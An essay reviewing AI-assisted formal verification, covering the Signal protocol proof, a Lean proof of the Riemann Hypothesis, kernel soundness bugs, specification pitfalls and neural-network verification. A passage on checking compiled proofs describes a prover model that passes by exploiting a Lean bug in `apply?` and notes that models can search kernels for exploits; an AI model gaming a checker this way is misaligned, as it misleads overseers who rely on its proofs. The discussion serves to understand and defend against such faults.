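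Cryptographic code is in some ways easier to verify, because a published standard usually states what each routine must compute. The tool Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean. Rust lets only one part of a program change a piece of memory at a time, so Aeneas can turn a routine that modifies memory into a mathematical function that returns the new contents. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes its use on code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, most of them with Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of Rust. If a person-year costs $150,000, seL4's proof cost about $345 per line of C. The comparison is rough because a kernel is harder to verify than a hash function, but that difference alone is unlikely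 to explain such a large gap.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks and kept its end-to-end theorem. The agents had a complete proof to follow, so comparing this with the six person-years spent on the original would be misleading. The port also introduces a new risk, because the theorem depends on definitions of C and assembly language that the agents had to translate too. If an agent mistranslated the rule for dividing negative numbers, for example, other agents might still find a proof, but the theorem would be about a language slightly different from C. Lean's kernel could not detect this because it has no access to the Rocq original.

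### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented a proof about libsignal, software that a large share of the world's phones run. The library is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. AlphaProof Code, a framework in which several AI models work with human experts, produced the proof about the compiled library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team worked on the binary for AArch64, the instruction set of modern Arm processors, with minimal scaffolding around it.

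According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers used a mix of models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents also wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux processes behave. Agents running on Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs, audited their own work and marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to look at again. The whole verification took four weeks.

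Tom's Hardware reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions of the binary. The binary keeps messages secret if it does what the protocol's description requires and if a system that follows that description keeps messages secret.

The theorems cover two stages of a conversation. In the first, called PQXDH, two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, their phones keep replacing the key, so someone who steals it once cannot read earlier messages and eventually loses access to later ones. Libnanews lists confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises among the properties proved.

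Each of these words can be defined in more than one way. To define confidentiality, the specification has to state what an attacker can intercept, alter and compute, and when the attacker may have had access to a phone. PQXDH, for example, is designed to keep messages secret from a future quantum computer, but its authentication of the other party still depends on an assumption that a quantum computer would break. A proof that "PQXDH is secure" could therefore mean several things.

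The specification and the description of the machine, which have to be trusted, come to about 26,000 lines, according to Libnanews. For every line that someone has to get right, there are roughly 250 lines of machine-checked proof. That is a very good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully. The proof doesn't cover the low-level cryptographic routines. The team represented each routine by a contract, a statement of what it is supposed to do, and assumed that the routine satisfies it. The theorem also doesn't cover the Signal app, which could copy a message before encrypting it.

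To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* makes the weaker claim that the protocol could not be verified with the bugs present. A failure to verify code may only mean that the search for a proof was poor, whereas a proof of insecurity shows that the specification forbids something real code has done, and so is not empty. The assumptions could still contradict each other, in which case one could prove both that the good code is secure and that the bad code is not.

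DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. Signal had already had smaller parts of the code verified, and UA.News reports that this sped up the analysis. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the company Cryspen helped to analyse PQXDH from 2023 and then worked with Signal on a new ratchet from the start of its design. Some of the hardest decisions about what the protocol should guarantee had therefore been made years before the agents began.

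### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Nobody will read 6.5 million lines of Lean about Signal. Mathematicians faced the same problem ten days later, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it as a Lean library. The library has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

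The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. In a joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they applied four criteria from a blog post published before Alpöge's announcement. The formal statement must be the right one, the library must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

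The first criterion needs a human reader, but not for long. Mathlib's formal statement amounts to this:

```
∀ s ∈ ℂ,  ( ζ(s) = 0  ∧  s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …}  ∧  s ≠ 1 )  →  Re(s) = 1/2
```

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function of a complex number s, and Re(s) is the real part of s. The function is undefined at s = 1, but functions in Lean must return a value for every argument, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point from the claim.

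A reader also has to check the definition of ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and it is never zero. Elsewhere that sum doesn't converge, so ζ needs a more complicated definition. If somebody had defined ζ(s) to be 1 wherever the sum fails to converge, the formula would look the same, but ζ would have no zeros and the "Riemann Hypothesis" would be trivially true. So it helps that Alpöge used Mathlib's definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The community put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to it.

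A library that compiles may still contain a gap. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints an attempt at a 1997 Putnam competition problem by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs. The attempt has a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, and it compiles. But in the inductive step, it tries several tactics that fail and then falls back on `apply?`, a command meant to search for suggestions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let this command report success without proving anything. A search that rewards whatever compiles can find such a bug without any intent to deceive.

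An audit of axioms catches many such gaps. It also exposes any use of `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code and so adds the entire compiler to the trusted base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements this way. Rubinstein's audit found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

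The kernel itself has had bugs. The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 stood for three days, until Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to skybrian's post. In September, Lean version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean (2026) credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. One of the bugs was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal can miss some equalities, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel inferred the third result from the stored ones anyway, so its answer could depend on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built input could exploit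 this to prove anything.

Running several separately written kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But programmers who implement the same rules can make the same mistake. In 2026, the independent kernel nanoda rejected both exploits of the memory bug but accepted a bogus proof that used another of Selsam's three bugs, as it had earlier accepted the Collatz refutation. A model that searches for exploits can also try each kernel in turn.

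Alpöge's proof therefore went through more than two checkers. Rubinstein replayed every file through Lean's kernel, and nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. The joint statement adds two more checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs are a stronger defence than another independent kernel because they address all the bugs that could make a checker accept a false proof. Someone still has to check the proofs about the checkers and trust that the programs run as written.

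On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after five hours. The original's 17 million lines were more than 200 times as many, so most of them were apparently unnecessary. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the widely repeated claim that a written version would fill 250,000 pages was a joke, for which Alpöge apologised.

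By early December nobody had reported an error, but human understanding was much less advanced. Rubinstein's working guide, 265 pages in its second version, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the central argument on 2 December. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

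Understanding a proof about software can be useful, even though the user only needs the theorem to be true. A person who works through the proof sometimes notices that it was suspiciously easy, or that it never used an assumption that ought to matter. Either can be a sign that the theorem is the wrong one. When agents write millions of lines in a few weeks, people lose that warning and have to look for errors in the specification directly.

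### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's paper on Signal, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and reports that most of the team's effort went into specifications. Writing specifications for real code also tested the published literature, which suggests that existing accounts of the protocol did not always match the program. Models helped with the specifications too, so they have probably become somewhat easier to draft. But AI has hardly changed the need for a person who knows the subject to read each one and decide whether it means what it should.

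Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, wants to keep that step. In an interview quoted in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, he rejects a world in which AI generates both the goals and the proofs, and so sits exams it has written itself. He favours a middle course in which models draft and people review. This is sensible for a strong team working on 26,000 lines. It is harder to see how it would work for all the software that agents now write, unless people have to review much less of each program.

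Draft formal statements contain errors that a kernel cannot detect. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gave a model 100 open conjectures in mathematics and backed its claimed solutions with Lean proofs. An audit of the draft statements found two mistakes. One statement omitted a change of scale between two coordinate systems, which would have made one of its assumptions impossible to satisfy. Another left out one of the properties it was meant to establish. Either could have passed the kernel, and they were corrected only because somebody compared the Lean text with the informal claim.

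A statement whose assumptions can never hold is true whatever follows them. In terms of lists, an example would be

```
for every list l,  if l is empty and 3 ∈ l,  then f(l) = 7
```

Every function f satisfies this, because no empty list contains 3. The contradiction is obvious when it fits on one line, but in a real specification half of it may come from a definition in another file. A prover that derives the contradiction will finish the proof faster than expected.

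A verifier can look for such faults mechanically. One way is to check that at least one concrete input meets all the assumptions, which would immediately expose the fault in the example above. Another is to break the program on purpose and see whether the broken program still meets the specification. DeepMind did this with the two old Signal bugs, though two bugs are a small sample of the ways an encryption library can fail. For the maximum of a list, replacing the program with one that adds the elements would reveal the weakness of the first specification, but only if somebody thought of trying addition.

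*Clever* (2025) uses a more demanding test. It reports that in earlier collections of verified-programming tasks, the formal specifications often failed to capture the ordinary-language description, and some contained hints about the code. A model could pass with a trivial program or by copying code from the specification. *Clever* replaces these with 161 hand-written specifications. The model must write its own specification from the ordinary-language description, then prove that it is equivalent to the hand-written one, meaning that both allow exactly the same programs. The first attempt at specifying the maximum of a list would fail this test.

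Public descriptions of a proof can mislead even when the specification is fine. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had joined forces to verify all the core "chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that produces short certificates showing that it ran a program correctly. The chips are the components that handle particular kinds of instruction. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), written after a bug came to light in the machine, explains which properties the proofs covered and for which parts. They covered less than someone who remembered only that SP1 Hypercube was "formally verified" would have expected.

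Equivalence proofs like Clever's are the most convincing check on an AI-written specification, but they need a correct specification for comparison. A published standard can supply one for a hash function. For Signal, experts had to work out what security should mean against an attacker who sometimes holds the phone, and they could draw on decades of research into that question.

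## What can proof assistants and type systems state about a neural network?

No document explains the design of a neural network's weights, whereas the people who specified Signal's security could start from a protocol that others had designed and explained. Most machine-checked theorems in this area therefore concern something other than the weights themselves, such as the code that trains them, the data used to test them, or the machine that the network steers. A few concern one particular network and its outputs.

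### Training code and test scores

A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its task. To do so, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Mistakes in the code that computes gradients are hard to notice because a network trained on slightly wrong gradients usually still learns something.

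In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill wrote Certigrad, a training system in Lean with a proof that its gradients are right. (Selsam later reported the three kernel bugs of September 2026.) Certigrad covers models that make random choices, so one run gives only an estimate of the gradient. Let θ stand for the weights, z for the random choices, L(θ) for the expected loss, and g(θ, z) for what the program returns. The theorem is that the estimates are correct on average:

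```
E_z[ g(θ, z) ]  =  ∇L(θ)
```

Certigrad's proof is about real numbers. To run the program, the team substituted floating-point numbers and an ordinary matrix library, and trusted both without proof. The program trained a small image model about as well as TensorFlow, a standard training library. Certigrad remained a demonstration, and Lean's developers have since replaced the version of Lean it depended on. Its theorem also holds for any loss function, including one that rewards the wrong behaviour.

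Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Coq in 2019 to prove bounds on how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new examples. In the simplest case, somebody tests the classifier on m examples that played no part in training. If those examples and all future ones come independently from the same source, then

```
P( true error rate > observed error rate + ε )  ≤  exp(−2mε²)
```

With 10,000 test examples and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0003. The bound holds for every classifier and every source of examples, regardless of the network's size, so it would apply to the largest language model.

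A bound based on the training examples is much harder to get. Training picks weights that fit those examples, so the proof has to cover every network that training might have picked, which multiplies the right-hand side by the number of possible networks. A network with 11,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 60,000 training examples, the right-hand side falls below 1 only if ε is greater than 1. An error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

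Bagnall and Stewart made the statistics behind a test score rigorous, although the statistics were seldom the weak point. The bound from test examples isn't vacuous, but it fails if future inputs come from a different source, and an attacker can ensure that they do.

### Particular networks

Proving something about a network's outputs in a proof assistant requires importing the network's weights. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell did this in Isabelle/HOL in 2023, with tools that import a trained classifier and support proofs about its safety or correctness. In Coq, Andrei Aleksandrov and Kim Völlinger formalised the piecewise linear functions that many networks are built from. In 2025 they and Leo Gummersbach added a formally verified tool that translates networks into Coq.

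None of this has been done for networks of a practical size. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra all had trouble with scale. They supported three kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in PyTorch, a standard library for training networks. A network with a million weights becomes a formula with a million numbers, which the proof assistant has to process. AI agents that are good at finding proofs probably help less here than with ordinary code, because the size of the formula is a problem even when the proof is already known.

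### One definition of a network

A network usually exists in several versions: the Python code that trained it, a file exported from that code, a verifier's copy of the file, and the instructions that run on a graphics processor. Someone can prove a property of one version while a company deploys another that differs, for example, in how it pads the edges of an image. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library meant to prevent this by using a single definition of the network for training, running and proving.

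TorchLean represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations such as "multiply by this matrix" or "replace negative numbers with zero". Lean contains a mathematical definition of each operation, and evaluating the nodes in order gives the meaning of the whole graph. The same graph can be evaluated on different kinds of number. The small network for the maximum of two numbers, r(a − b) + r(b), returns 5 for a = 5 and b = 3. If a is instead the interval from 4 to 6 and b the interval from 1 to 3, it returns the interval from 2 to 8. George and colleagues prove, for a supported set of operations, that the computed interval always contains the true value. In this example the true values run only from 4 to 6, so the computed interval is correct but wider than necessary.

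They also prove that backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, gives the correct derivative for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. The proof goes through the graph node by node. In the example, b feeds into two nodes. If a > b > 0, the first contributes −1 to the derivative with respect to b and the second contributes +1. Backpropagation adds them to get 0, which is correct because the maximum is a and doesn't depend on b. At a = b, the function r has no derivative, so the theorem excludes that point.

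For graphs without random choices, this covers much of what Certigrad did and supports many more operations. It includes attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text, and single layers built around it. It doesn't yet include complete GPT-style models or the masked blocks they consist of.

Some of TorchLean's statements are much weaker than they sound. For example, the library has a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention block by block, equals ordinary attention. But the paper's code sketch defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention and ignores the block settings, so Lean accepts the equation because both sides are the same by definition. George and colleagues say that they have not verified the block-by-block program that runs on a graphics processor. A theorem about the block-by-block method would have to define the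 running totals the method keeps and show that they end at the right answer.

Floating-point arithmetic is also a difficulty, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In the common 32-bit format, let t = 2⁻²⁴. Then (1 + t) + t gives 1, because rounding discards each t, whereas 1 + (t + t) gives about 1.00000012. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, so even the same network on the same input can give slightly different results. Such differences matter when someone looks for them, as in 2020, when Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical error to break networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

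TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, and George and colleagues prove that its basic operations return the exact result correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. One step in the search for a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, so in practice people run the network on ordinary hardware and assume that its results match the model's. TorchLean lets them write this assumption into the theorem, where a reader can see it.

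A safer way to use outside tools is to check their output in Lean. A network verifier automatically tries to prove an input-output property of a trained network. It produces bounds, which a checker written in Lean recomputes step by step. The checker rejects bad bounds, much as Isabelle rejects a bad proof from an outside prover. However, for the competition-style benchmark in the paper, a Python script first translates the network and the property into a form Lean can read, and nobody has proved the script correct.

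That benchmark has 30 questions about a small network that reads handwritten digits. The best Lean method confirmed 6 properties, and an outside verifier confirmed 13. George and colleagues call the 6 "Lean-verified", but their checker used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which were opaque to the kernel. A program written in Lean accepted the results, but the kernel did not check a proof of them, so the trusted base also includes Lean's compiler and the processor's arithmetic. The logical model for Lean's built-in numbers that appeared in August 2026 may help to reduce what must be trusted.

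### What types rule out

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a matrix or a stack of images. In most machine-learning code, an operation on tensors with incompatible shapes fails only when the program runs. Sometimes it doesn't fail at all, because the library stretches one tensor to fit the other. In TorchLean the shape is part of the type, which makes it a dependent type. Matrix multiplication has the type

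```
Tensor ℝ [k, m]  →  Tensor ℝ [m, n]  →  Tensor ℝ [k, n]
```

and the type checker rejects any program in which the two values of m differ.

Suppose a classifier gives 32 images a score for each of 10 classes, and a programmer wants to add one correction per class. If the programmer mistakenly adds one per image, the type checker reports an error, because that takes 32 corrections and there are only 10. With a batch of exactly 10 images, a list with one correction per image has the same type as a list with one per class, so the checker can't catch the mistake. TorchLean still requires the programmer to write out how the list is expanded to match the table of scores, so the mistake is visible in the code.

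Shape types prevent many real bugs with very little overhead. They don't specify how the network behaves, because a well-trained network and one with random weights have the same type.

Refinement types can also state the range of a network's outputs. A classifier's last operation is often softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If there are ten classes, "ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1" is then a correct output type whatever the weights are, and a proof needs to mention only the last operation. Most of the ranges that people care about depend on the weights. A type can state those too, but somebody has to examine the trained network to find out whether it meets them.

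### A car in a crosswind

Vehicle is a small language for writing down such requirements. It connects three kinds of tool that otherwise have little in common: training libraries, network verifiers and proof assistants. Daggitt and colleagues use it on a classic problem in which a car has to stay on a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step the following happens, where a prime marks the new value:

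```
wind′      =  wind + shift
position′  =  position + velocity + wind′
sensor′    =  position′ + error′
velocity′  =  velocity + controller(sensor′, sensor)
```

The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The controller is a trained network that receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car should always stay on the road, within 3 units of the centre.

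The network has no access to the wind or the true position, so a requirement on the network alone can't mention them. Daggitt and colleagues use this one, where x is the current reading and y the previous one:

```
ψ:  for all x, y between −3.25 and 3.25,
        −1.25 < controller(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25
```

One can read ψ as a refinement type for the controller, with an output range that depends on the inputs. Engineers working on the rest of the car can rely on ψ as an interface without inspecting the network.

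### The embedding gap

The readings x and y are distances on a road. Networks often receive something else. Suppose the developers trained this one on readings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, using u = (x + 4)/8 for the current reading and w = (y + 4)/8 for the previous one. A verifier works with the network's own inputs, so it needs the requirement in terms of u and w. Since x = 8u − 4 and y = 8w − 4, the requirement becomes

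```
for all u, w between 0.09375 and 0.90625,
    2.75 < network(u, w) + 16u − 8w < 5.25
```

This formula is hard to recognise as a statement about a car. If a developer later changes the rescaling to (x + 5)/10 and forgets to update the formula, the verifier will check it against wrongly scaled readings. Vehicle's developers use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the requirement in the problem's own units and the verifier's version. In Vehicle, the user states the requirement in those units and writes the rescaling as an ordinary function, and the compiler produces the verifier's version.

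The compiler then turns the requirement into a search for a counterexample. Marabou, a network verifier, checks whether any permitted readings make the middle expression at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. If Marabou proves that none do, ψ holds.

This works because we can write the rescaling as a formula. A controller that receives camera images would need a formula relating each possible image to the car's position, and no such formula exists for most concepts people care about.

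### From the verifier's answer to the whole car

Marabou's result covers a single call to the network, and induction in the proof assistant extends it to a drive of any length. The claim proved by induction is that position + velocity + wind always stays strictly between −2 and 2. The wind can add at most 1 before the next step, so if the claim holds at one step, the next position is within 3 of the centre and the next reading is within 3.25. The readings are then in the range that ψ covers.

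It remains to show that the quantity stays in its range. By ψ, the controller returns sensor − 2·sensor′ + d for some d between −1.25 and 1.25. The second equation of the model gives velocity + wind′ = position′ − position. Substituting both,

```
position′ + velocity′ + wind′
    =  2·position′ − position + sensor − 2·sensor′ + d
    =  error − 2·error′ + d
```

The errors contribute at most 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and d contributes less than 1.25, so the total is less than 2 in absolute value. If the car starts at rest in the centre of the road with no wind, it never leaves the road.

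Daggitt and colleagues describe the general pattern in a form equivalent to this:

```
ψ(N)   and   ∀f ( ψ(f) → Φ(Car(f)) )
```

N is the trained network, Car(f) is the model of the car and wind with f as the controller, and Φ is the requirement that the car stay on the road. The second half is higher-order because f ranges over functions. It contains no reference to neural networks, so only the first half needs checking again after retraining.

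It also makes mistakes in ψ fairly harmless, because the induction fails if ψ is too weak and Marabou finds a counterexample if ψ is too strong. AI that is good at proofs could therefore look for a suitable ψ by trial and error. But an error in Φ or in the model of the car can pass both checks.

Vehicle can export the result to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In Rocq, the exported file declares the controller as a function without a definition and adds ψ as an axiom. In Isabelle/HOL, ψ becomes an assumption of the theorems that use it. The Agda and Rocq versions can also compare the network file with the one that Marabou checked, to catch accidental swaps.

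The proof assistant doesn't check Marabou's work, so the trusted base grows to include Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. If Marabou were wrong, the axiom would usually not make Rocq inconsistent, because some other function satisfies ψ. The theorem would then be about that function instead of the network in the car. Some network verifiers can now produce independently checkable proofs, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect these to Vehicle.

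TorchLean puts the network inside the proof assistant, while Vehicle keeps it outside. For a fixed controller with a clear interface, Vehicle's approach seems more practical today because it can use the fastest verifiers and is easy to connect to proof assistants. Each of the four connections took only about 900 to 1,500 lines of code, not counting a tensor library. Vehicle's approach would not help someone prove how a network arrives at its answers.

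The crosswind example is also easier than it looks, because the formula y − 2x satisfies ψ exactly. Anyone who can write the specification can therefore use that formula as the controller, without training a network.

The second example, a device that chooses doses of an antibiotic, is closer to a real use. The network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white cell count, age and weight. The team proved in Rocq that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. To guarantee this, ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stay below the limit. The theorem assumes that the body can be modelled as a single volume of blood, which is a standard simplification, and that nobody gives a dose before the previous one has peaked.

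The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, much shorter than what AI agents produced for xv6 or Signal. The specification excludes overdoses and negative doses, but a network that always prescribes nothing would satisfy it, and no prover would report this gap. Daggitt and colleagues rely on training to make the doses useful.

### Turning a specification into a loss

A network trained only on examples will often violate a requirement that was left out of training. One remedy is to turn the requirement into a loss and train on that too. A differentiable logic does this by assigning every formula a number that a training algorithm can gradually improve.

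DL2, one of the first, gives the value 0 to a formula that holds and a larger value the more badly it fails:

```
a ≤ b      becomes   max(a − b, 0)
A and B    becomes   A + B
A or B     becomes   A × B
```

If the car's current reading x is 1, its previous reading y is 0, and the network returns 0, then controller(x, y) + 2x − y is 2. This is 0.75 over the limit, so the loss is 0.75. Lowering the output reduces the loss by the same amount, until the loss reaches 0 at an output of −0.75.

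Other differentiable logics come from fuzzy logic, in which truth values lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Gödel's version defines "A and B" as the smaller of the two values. If A is 0.2 and B is 0.9, improving B to 1 leaves the result at 0.2, so the improvement does not count in training. Product logic multiplies the values, so the same improvement raises the result from 0.18 to 0.2. A logic has "shadow-lifting" if improving either part improves the whole. But in product logic, "A and A" has a lower value than A, so writing the same requirement twice changes the loss. DL2 has a similar fault because it counts a repeated requirement twice.

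Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no choice of "and" can have shadow-lifting, give "A and A" the same value as A, and also be associative, which means the grouping of three requirements makes no difference. Training on two specifications that mean the same in ordinary logic can therefore produce different networks.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, formalise six of these logics in Rocq to make rigorous comparison possible. They use dependent types to ensure that every formula is legal in its logic. DL2, for example, has no negation, so nobody can write a negated formula in it and get a meaningless loss. Affeldt and colleagues prove which logics have shadow-lifting and which obey the usual algebraic laws, and they give rules of inference for DL2 with a proof that the rules are sound. In the process, they found and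 corrected errors in published work and filled gaps in earlier proofs. Their theorems concern the translation from a formula to a loss, and hold whether or not any network learns to satisfy the formula.

A low loss does not prove that the network meets the requirement. ψ covers infinitely many pairs of readings, but training can compute the loss at only finitely many, so even a loss of exactly 0 leaves the pairs in between unchecked. The loss is also usually reported as an average. A mean loss of 0.0001 over 10,000 pairs could come from a single pair at which the controller violates its limit by a full unit, and one such violation could put the car off the road.

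Training on the requirement is still worthwhile, because a verifier can only confirm a property that the network has. Daggitt and colleagues trained the dosing network, which has about 9,000 weights, on a loss generated from its specification, then ran the verifier Marabou on the trained network.

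## How are properties of a trained network checked, and how far does this scale?

When Daggitt and colleagues ran Marabou on the dosing network, the verifier had to rule out violations at infinitely many inputs, which no tool can do by trying them one at a time. A network verifier computes bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the region into smaller cases.

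### Bounds on a very small network

The usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". Here is a network with one input and two such units:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),    for x between −1 and 1
```

The claim to prove is y ≤ 1.5. It is true because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. But a verifier has to establish this from the weights alone.

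Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. As x runs from −1 to 1, each unit returns a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2, which isn't good enough. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x, which would have to be 1 and −1 at once for the sum to reach 2.

A linear bound keeps the connection to x. The graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the graph of ReLU(−x) never rises above the mirror image of that line:

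```
ReLU(x)    ≤  (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x)   ≤  (1 − x)/2
y          ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2  =  1
```

The x cancels, which proves the claim without splitting it into cases. In general, if a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line gives the bound ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1, so a verifier can choose which slope to use for each unit's lower bound. Suppose the goal is to prove y ≥ −0.5. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With the same slope for both units, the terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is enough. The best verifiers search for good slopes with gradient methods like those used to train networks.

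Zonotopes, another common way to keep track of shared inputs, represent every value as a fixed number plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Here ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 + e/4 and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 + f/4, where the new unknowns e and f cover the error of the straight-line approximation. The sum is 1/2 + e/4 + f/4, which is again at most 1.

### Splitting into cases

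Even interval arithmetic succeeds if the verifier splits the input range at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. So y ≤ 1 in both cases.

Bounds and splitting work best together. Take a slightly different network on the same range, with the claim w ≤ 0.6:

```
w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

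The true maximum of w is 0.5, but the linear bounds can prove only w ≤ 0.75. If the verifier splits at x = 0, both units return 0 on the negative half. On the positive half, ReLU(x) is x, and the lower bound ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ (x − 0.5)/2 gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The second unit can still be active or inactive on that half, but the verifier does not need to treat the two cases separately.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for the whole input region and, if they don't settle the question, looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part, dropping any part where the bounds prove the claim. If a network has five inputs, the verifier can split the input ranges. For an image with thousands of pixels, it usually works better to pick one ReLU unit and treat negative and positive inputs to that unit as separate cases.

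Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and standard methods find its exact maximum. A verifier that splits on units therefore always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues note that tools built on bounds alone gave up this completeness to handle larger networks, and that newer tools recover it by adding branch and bound.

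### Why the cases can multiply

A unit is undecided if its input is negative for some network inputs in the region and positive for others. For n undecided units, up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs are possible, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

The number of undecided units depends on how the network computes its result as well as on the result itself. Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) equals z, and its unit is decided. ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its units are undecided. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite networks using this principle to turn easy verification tasks into hard ones, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

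In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, which showed that the explosion of cases is more than a weakness of one method. NP-completeness means that a violation is easy to check once found, but a fast method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One member of that family is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". To turn this into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause holds exactly when

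```
ReLU( 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c) )  =  0
```

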